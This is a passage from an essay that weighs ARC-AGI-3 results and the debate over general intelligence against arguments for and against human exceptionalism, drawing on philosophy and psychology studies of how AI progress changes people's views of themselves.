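But a person who plays one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the standard setup. The results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's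 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. In the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The adapted score therefore seems fairer for comparing the model with people. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to pass in the standard setup.

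### Generality or one more beaten task?

The case for generality rests on efficiency as well as scores. ARC Prize had expected machines that solved a game to still need many more actions than people. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions on each level among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The games were unfamiliar and the model had to find out the goal for itself, so it could not have done this with only a large stock of memorised solutions.

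But counting actions leaves out much of Chollet's denominator, which includes everything a player learned before the game began. For a language model, that means what it learned from trillions of words. Counting actions also leaves out what each action costs. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while a run of GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup cost at least $17,000. Even spread over a hundred games, that would be at least $170 per game.

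Another worry is that the test measures only how good a system is at this kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection to the whole ARC series, and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives it some support. Frieder took a freely available language model, compressed it to run on modest hardware, and built software around it specifically for these tests. The resulting systems scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder credits many separate engineering choices rather than a single breakthrough. If engineers can get that far by tailoring a system to the test, a high score is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. But Frieder did not train the system on the test games, so it still had to discover their rules while playing.

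The history of the tests is also a reason not to read too much into any one of them. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the news site The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated, yet every leading model scored under 1% on the new games. Success at inferring rules from grids had not carried over to games in which the player has to explore. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the standard setup was partly responsible for the low scores, but the later models were also better. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's success "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. Most situations in life lack the games' fixed rules and definite goals.

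The most informative score may therefore be the one that models get on a new kind of test before anyone has had time to prepare for it. The leading models of March 2026 did badly by that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra has not yet been tested on anything equally unfamiliar.

The name of the test can also mislead. Mitchell recalls that in 1976 Drew McDermott advised programmers to call part of a program "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood something. Whatever the test is called, a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would show that a machine can quickly learn small, unfamiliar games with fixed rules. That is impressive, and much more general than winning at chess, but calling it general intelligence requires further argument. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) likewise praises the result but denies that it proves AGI, "despite the name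 of the task".

Failures on narrow tasks can mislead too. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested language models on Zork, a text adventure game from 1977, found that they played poorly, and cited the first-step fallacy. Poor play at one old game is a reason to doubt that those models could do everything, but it doesn't show that progress will stop there. Within months, newer models were learning the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

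### Strange intelligence

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, while still getting low scores on games that untrained people can play. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no good answer to whether such a model is above or below human level.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are enormously many of both, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a machine scores 95 at mathematics and 40 at household tasks, while a person scores 50 and 90. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total and household tasks for 30%, the machine scores higher, 78.5 to 62. If the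 weights are reversed, the person scores higher, 78 to 56.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. In their view, neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, shows whether a system has broad ability. When an invisible change to an image makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, critics conclude that the network never understood what it was looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. IQ tests may predict other abilities in people, but that does not show that they would do so in AI.

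If they are right, the continuum in the first-step argument does not exist, so it makes no sense to ask how far along it machines have come. Progress would still be meaningful, because a new model that is better than an old one at nearly everything has the broader ability under any reasonable weighting. This is roughly how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with the original ChatGPT. Weighting becomes a problem when each side is better at some tasks, as is still the case with people and machines.

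### Tasks with an answer key

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results someone can verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. This pattern matters especially for claims about judgement. Marcus had predicted in September that GPT-6 Astra would do best where answers are checkable and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but that users complained of failures.

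Training methods probably explain part of the gap. A computer can check a proof in Lean or tell who has won a game, so a model can practise millions of times and learn from each result. No program can tell whether a historian's thesis is worth arguing. People can rate such work, but slowly, and they often disagree.

Test results are limited evidence of general ability. A test needs a way to score the answers, so tests mostly sample the work that is easiest for machines to learn. A model could pass every existing test and still be much weaker at work that nobody knows how to score. But without an agreed standard for open-ended work, critics also struggle to show that a machine does it badly, or that most people do it well.

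### What a general machine would show about people

If a machine learned every kind of task as efficiently as people do, including open-ended ones, it would show that some procedure that runs on a computer is enough for general ability (conclusion 1). That would refute the claim that broad competence requires a living body or an immaterial soul.

Conclusion 2 would remain open. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity (acting as people do) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mechanisms). Generality describes what a system can do, so a machine could be fully general and still use different mechanisms from people. Breadth rules out some explanations, such as a separate memorised answer for each task, but there may be several ways to build a general learner, just as there are several ways to add.

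A general machine might also change how people think of their own generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in doubting that people have a single all-purpose ability. Evolution prepared us well for some kinds of thinking, such as learning a language, and poorly for others, such as abstract logic. If they are right, a machine that matched us on every task would have matched a collection of particular talents, and there might be no single human procedure for it to share.

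A machine and a person can do equally well on a task without the results showing how the person did it, and ARC-AGI-3 is a small example. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the games and wrote itself plans such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which meant changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. The people in ARC Prize's study also solved the games, but they had no scratch pad, and their move counts do not show what they were keeping track of in their heads.

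## What machine performance implies for human exceptionalism

Anyone who thought that only people could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game had to give up that belief when GPT-6 Astra did it. Someone who thinks that a person matters more than a machine did not have to give up anything. People call both beliefs human exceptionalism, along with another about the nature of the mind. The three claims are:

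1. Only humans can do certain things, such as writing an essay or proving a theorem.
2. Human minds differ in kind from everything else, for example because they have souls or real understanding.
3. Human beings have a worth that nothing else has.

A machine refutes the claim that only humans can do something by doing it, provided that the test really measures that ability. Animals had already refuted many such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* gives examples of behavior once thought to be uniquely human: elephants live in extended families, meerkats risk their own safety to stay with sick relatives, and some animals seem to deceive one another. Machines now do well at language, reason and logic, which the psychologist Benoît Monin says people used to point to when they compared themselves with animals (quoted in Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous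 AI*).

A unique combination of abilities is weak evidence of special worth. People may still be the only beings that both prove theorems and grieve, but the platypus also has a unique combination of traits. It lays eggs, produces milk and has venomous spurs, and few people think this gives it special worth.

The claim that human minds differ in kind is harder to refute. A machine's success at a task counts against the claim only if the task was supposed to require whatever makes human minds different. Descartes, for example, held that nothing could converse without reason. But someone who believes that people have souls, and never thought chess required one, has no reason to give up that belief when a computer wins. Evidence that a machine works as people do would also count against a difference in kind, but so far researchers have found such evidence only for small parts of tasks.

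To refute the claim about worth, a critic also has to assume that human worth depends on what humans alone can do or are. Some defenders of exceptionalism accept this assumption. Humanize's *on human exceptionalism* (2025), from a website of the Discovery Institute, an advocacy group, defines exceptionalism as the idea that humans are distinctive and should have moral value "in accordance with that distinctiveness". It gives the example of a driver who must hit either a dog or a young girl. Most people would hit the dog, which the article attributes to the child's greater value. But the girl can't prove theorems any more than the dog can, and no driver would choose differently on learning that a computer can prove them. The example supports the belief in a child's worth, but not the idea that her worth depends on a distinctive ability.

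### Klowden and Tao on the "god of the gaps"

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao consider what people could say about themselves if AI matched or surpassed human experts in every practical respect. They describe three extreme responses and reject them all.

One option is to care only about technique. Mathematicians would manipulate symbols according to rules, scientists would "shut up and calculate", and artists would produce whatever the client ordered. It would then make no difference whether a person or a machine did the work. Klowden and Tao object that this approach gives no guidance on what to investigate or how to inspire students.

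Others welcome the replacement of human thought because they believe machines will soon do all of it better. Critics warn that people might then lose the ability to control or even understand the systems running their civilisation.

The remaining response is to give human intellect an ineffable special status that no machine could share, however well it performed. Klowden and Tao think this leads to a double standard. People are also unreliable, good at some things and bad at others, and sometimes get the right answer through rote memory or lucky word association. When a machine does the same, critics take it as proof that the machine is only a "stochastic parrot". Klowden and Tao suggest that people who take this position may be denying an uncomfortable truth, that some human abilities are "not that much more sophisticated in nature" than the algorithms that imitate them.

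They also warn that the position could turn into a "god of the gaps" philosophy. The phrase comes from theology, where it describes crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, so that God's role shrinks with every discovery. Defining humanity by what AI cannot yet do has the same problem, because the list of uniquely human abilities gets shorter with every advance.

Their own paper shows how quickly this can happen. In March 2026 they wrote that a completely autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep mathematical conjectures, and two months later OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. They also suggested that the ability to explain and defend one's creative process could still distinguish people from machines, but asked whether we would have to move the goalposts again if AI learned to do this too.

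The complaint about a double standard is fair against anyone who counts a machine's mistakes as evidence but ignores similar mistakes by people. The suggestion about sophistication needs more evidence, because a fairly simple algorithm may imitate the results of a much more complicated human ability, just as a rock can imitate a foot in Gunderson's game. Klowden and Tao are therefore right to qualify the suggestion with "perhaps" and "some". It is plausible for fitting a formula to a table, where Qin and Simon recorded people taking roughly the same steps as BACON, but nobody has comparable evidence about how mathematicians find proofs.

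The "god of the gaps" warning works better against lists of tasks than against differences that were never about success at tasks, such as being mortal or having grown up in a family. Griffiths describes human intelligence as a way of coping with one brain and a short life, which is also a difference that remains when a machine gets better results. Like Turing's onion, the warning draws on past experience, so a list that has been shrinking for decades may still contain something that no machine will ever do, though anyone who believes this should be able to say what it is.

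### Is AI like the Copernican revolution?

In place of these extremes, Klowden and Tao propose a Copernican view. Astronomers once thought the Earth was the centre of the universe and fundamentally different from the heavens, but later learned that it is one planet among many and that the same laws of nature apply everywhere. Klowden and Tao think we have treated human intelligence as the centre of a "cognitive universe" and are now finding, or making, other intelligences. They would put human and artificial intelligence in the same basic category, with many differences between them, and stop arguing about which is the centre. On this view, we could still care most about human concerns, as we care most about the Earth, and use AI to look at our own thinking from outside.

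*Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) places AI after three earlier revolutions in how humans see themselves. Copernicus removed us from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the top of the living world, and Freud from full control of our own minds. AI now challenges our position at the "apex of intelligence". The paper, whose authors include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, does not claim that AI is broadly superior to people. It refers only to strong performance on tasks under specified conditions.

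But success at a task did not settle the question in astronomy. Ptolemy's model, with a stationary Earth at the centre, predicted where the planets would appear in the sky about as well as Copernicus's did. Better evidence came from Galileo's telescope. In Ptolemy's model, Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so we should never see it nearly full. Galileo saw it go through a complete set of phases, like the Moon, which meant that it went round the Sun. He also found four moons going round Jupiter, so not everything went round the Earth.

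Cambria and colleagues overstate the case when they call these observations irrefutable evidence that the Earth was not the centre of the cosmos. Tycho Brahe's earlier model, in which the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round a stationary Earth, predicts the same phases of Venus. Newton later gave a strong reason to reject Tycho's model by explaining the motions of planets and falling objects with the same laws. In the 1720s James Bradley found that the stars seem to shift slightly during the year because the Earth is moving.

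People and machines can get the same results on a task in very different ways, just as Earth-centered and Sun-centered models could both predict where planets would appear. The phases of Venus helped astronomers choose between those models. Similar evidence for minds would show how people and machines get their results. Studies of chess concepts and language models provide a little of this evidence, but they have not produced a theory that covers both people and machines, as Newton's laws covered both the Earth and the planets.

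Klowden and Tao could reply that they meant only that people and machines both count as intelligent. Performance is enough to establish this if intelligence means the ability to get results. But whales and submarines both travel underwater, and only whales are alive. Similarly, classing people and machines together as intelligent would show little about whether human minds differ in kind.

A different argument better supports the idea that intelligence has no centre. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no neutral way to combine many abilities into a single scale of intelligence. If they are right, humans were never at the top of such a scale, and this would have been true even if nobody had built a computer. Their argument also makes it hard for Cambria and colleagues to say that AI is challenging our place at the top.

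### Planets that people built

Another weakness of the comparison is that engineers trained language models on human writing, whereas nobody designed Mars to resemble the Earth, so we should expect some resemblance between the models and humans.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober make this difference central to their argument about consciousness in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that if we met aliens whose behaviour was as sophisticated as ours, we should assume that the aliens were conscious. Otherwise we would have to believe that humans had been inexplicably lucky to become conscious when similar beings elsewhere had not. They do not extend this assumption to a machine designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, because the design explains the signs whether or not the machine is conscious.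 In workshop slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) add that their argument about machines does not apply to AI that isn't based on imitation.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that we judge other people to be conscious from how they behave with us, so if a machine behaved in exactly the same way, any reason for treating it differently would have to come from outside the interaction. The paper takes such reasons to be metaphysical commitments. But facts about how something was made also come from outside the interaction, and they are ordinary evidence. When we learn that Jones, in Block's example, plays two grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other, we change our minds about his chess ability without relying on metaphysics.

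The worry about imitation matters less for skills than for feelings. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the machine learned to write it. The performance of an AI trained on human work can therefore refute a claim that only humans have some ability, but the AI's reports of pain or loneliness remain weak evidence that it has feelings.

### What people do when machines catch up

Psychologists have tested how news about AI affects people's ideas about themselves. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports five studies, with 5,111 participants, based on a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each attribute, and their ratings supported this division.

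In the main test, as Simmons describes it, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or what makes trees remarkable, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. The researchers had also expected lower ratings for the shared attributes but did not find them. Further studies tested whether participants were simply treating AI as human or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

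Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, though that name usually refers to people deciding that an ability never mattered once a machine has it. In this case, people still thought logic mattered, but they gave more importance to love and personality.

*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) had reported something similar in an earlier set of experiments. A preliminary study found that a computer's defeat of a human Go champion threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely than others to regard qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or to think people superior in them. A fourth found that people who felt humans had lost their distinctiveness in one area placed more value on another. Psychologists use the term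 "social creativity" for this strategy, in which a group that no longer stands out in one respect finds another in which it does.

Later research gives a less consistent picture. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments in China with 920 participants. They distinguished agency, which includes planning, communication and thought, from experience, which includes desires, personality and emotions. In the first two experiments, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, while others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little. In the third, everyone read about progress in robots' agency, and then either that it was now like human agency or that it was fundamentally different. Participants rated each ability from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential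 for humans).

| Experiment | What participants read about robots | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | High agency | 4.65 | |
| | Nothing | 5.01 | |
| | Low agency | 5.20 | |
| 2 (350 people) | High agency | 4.85 | 6.12 |
| | Low agency | 5.27 | 6.19 |
| 3 (330 people) | Agency like ours | 4.63 | 6.21 |
| | Agency unlike ours | 4.84 | 6.16 |

This reverses the earlier pattern. People gave less importance to the ability that machines had acquired and did not give more to the alternative. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The earlier studies used abilities machines have long had, such as computation, so people may already have considered them unimportant to being human. And all participants in the later experiments were thinking about robots, which may have raised everyone's ratings of experience to the same high level.

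The effects on agency were moderate to small. The high- and low-agency groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations in the first experiment. From the reported averages, the difference was about 0.48 in the second and only about 0.23 in the third. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to a feeling that the line between humans and machines is blurring, but in their second experiment this feeling accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.42-point difference, or about a fifth.

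Their scale also allows a simpler explanation. It runs from robots at one end to humans at the other, so a participant who has just learned that robots can plan may give a lower rating, closer to the middle, because planning now seems more important for robots, even if it seems as important for humans as before.

Other studies have found that contact with AI can change people's views in either direction. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own agency and experience before and after reading a language model's responses. Afterwards, people rated themselves higher on both but considered both less uniquely human. *Moving the Goal Posts* found that when people judged a sculpture made by a person, they gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI if they had first judged one made by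 AI.

*AI-induced dehumanization* gives some support to the fears of Weizenbaum and Vallor. When machines seemed socially and emotionally capable, people saw the machines as more human but saw employees as less human and treated those employees worse. Employees seemed more human by comparison when the machines had abilities unlike any human's.

People can see machines as a threat to human distinctiveness without becoming hostile to them. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could have minds rated them a greater threat to human distinctiveness (an average of 5.06, compared with 4.08), but also expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff.

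Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they ask whether people will get used to AI and stop reacting this way. For now, people still seem able to point to feelings as something that sets humans apart from machines. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

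### A motive is not a refutation

People could be right to value love and personality even if, as these experiments might suggest, they do so only because machines have beaten them at logic. Similarly, Kepler's third law is correct even though he wanted to find musical harmony in the heavens. To find out whether love is more essential to being human than logic, we have to look at the reasons for thinking so.

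The experiments weaken the case for using wide agreement about what is essential to being human as a guide to human nature. If people's ratings of what is essential rise after they read a short article about AI, their agreement may partly reflect a shared wish to be different. But the ratings may also have changed for a good reason. Someone who takes "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart" should give different answers after learning what machines can do. This explanation fits the results of Xu and colleagues fairly well, but it fits Santoro and Monin's less well, because their participants should then have rated logic lower.

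People who play down human abilities can be biased too. *LLMorphism* (2026) is named after a bias, the belief that human minds work like language models. People have long taken fluent speech as a sign of a human mind. Now that machines speak fluently, some may reason backwards that people must think as the machines do. The paper proposes this bias as a subject for research and does not show how common it is. Someone who holds the belief because of bias may still be right, and so may someone who rejects it because they find it insulting.

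### If worth rests on reason

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings are persons, who exist as ends in themselves, while everything else in nature is a thing with only relative value. If he was right, machines make it impossible to keep all three of these beliefs:

- Reason gives a being its special worth.
- Some machines have reason.
- No machine has that worth.

If human worth rests on the ability to reason, and machines can reason, then machines have to be given the status of persons. Someone who finds that absurd has to base human worth on something else or deny that machines reason in the relevant sense.

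In 1996 the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that people, unlike other animals, can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Proving a theorem does not require this, so even the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is little evidence that a machine can question its desires this way. Korsgaard was distinguishing people from animals, so she can't have chosen the criterion to exclude language models. But language models already produce text that weighs reasons for and against an action. To exclude them, a follower of Korsgaard would have to show that they have no desires to step back from. According to Oxford University Press, the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock bases special human worth on a longer list that includes autonomy, moral responsibility, altruism and the desire for self-respect.

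The Nonhuman Rights Project asked courts in New York to recognise particular chimpanzees as legal persons, citing dozens of abilities, including planning, working memory, a sense of number and communication. Machines can pass tests of several of these. The list also includes self-consciousness and empathy, but passing a test would be much less convincing evidence that a machine has either.

The best objection to basing worth on reason is that babies and people in comas cannot reflect on their desires, yet hurting them wrongs them. The philosopher Allen Wood answers that a being also counts if it could become rational, used to be rational, or has part of a rational nature, which includes babies and coma patients. But if part of a rational nature is enough, it becomes harder to explain why a machine that reasons well about mathematics has no part of one.

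### If worth rests on feeling

Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. If moral status depends on being able to suffer, winning at chess or proving a theorem doesn't change a machine's status or ours. On this view, a baby has moral status because it can feel pain. Many animals can suffer too, so the view also implies that humans are not the only beings with worth.

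*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* discusses the possibility that insects are sentient and that AI systems soon might be. If an insect's interests counted for only a millionth of a person's, the interests of a billion insects would still count for as much as those of a thousand people. Developers can also copy an AI system as many times as their computers allow. Someone who thinks human interests should come first has to reject this kind of addition, give feelings less importance, or accept that the interests of enough insects or AI systems could outweigh those of humans, which most people would find appalling.

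It is also hard to know which machines feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument implies that we should be cautious about the most obvious evidence, a machine's statement that it is suffering, because its training text is full of people saying that they are suffering.

### If worth rests on relationships or on being human

In *Humanity without superiority*, Schneider advises us to stop basing human value on whatever makes us better than everything else. He compares this habit to tying Christian faith to a reading of Genesis that a new fact might disprove, which Augustine warned against. He also thinks superiority is a dangerous basis for worth because people have used it to deny the humanity of those they wanted to enslave. He prefers accounts such as the Confucian one, in which a person's value lies in roles and relationships. Even if machines surpassed us in everything, we would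 still be valuable to ourselves and one another.

No test result could refute this view, but it struggles to explain the worth of people whom nobody values. A prisoner without friends or family has as much worth as anyone else, even if despair has stopped him from valuing himself. Basing worth on relationships may also fail to exclude machines, since some people are already attached to chatbots. And Schneider's claim that "we matter because we matter" gives no reason to someone who doubts that we do. Schneider could answer that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that it is better to stop at a prisoner's life than at his exam results.

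Others hold that belonging to the human community is enough. This criterion covers the prisoner, the baby and the patient in a coma, and it excludes machines however well they perform. The Vatican's note reaches a similar conclusion on religious grounds. The philosopher Peter Singer objects that this view resembles racism. A racist gives more weight to the interests of his own race, and a "speciesist" does the same for his own species. Singer argues that group membership is not a reason to do so in either case. The objection is serious, because shared genes seem no more relevant to how we should treat someone than a shared skin colour.

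A defender can reply that people may favour those close to them without thinking that others are worth less. A mother who rescues her own child first doesn't believe that the neighbours' children matter less. This might justify putting people before machines, but it is a weaker claim than that humans have unique worth. Klowden and Tao make a similar point about the Earth, which we can put first while accepting that other planets would matter as much to their own inhabitants. A machine would be in the position of those inhabitants only if something mattered to it, and we can't tell from its success at a task whether anything does.
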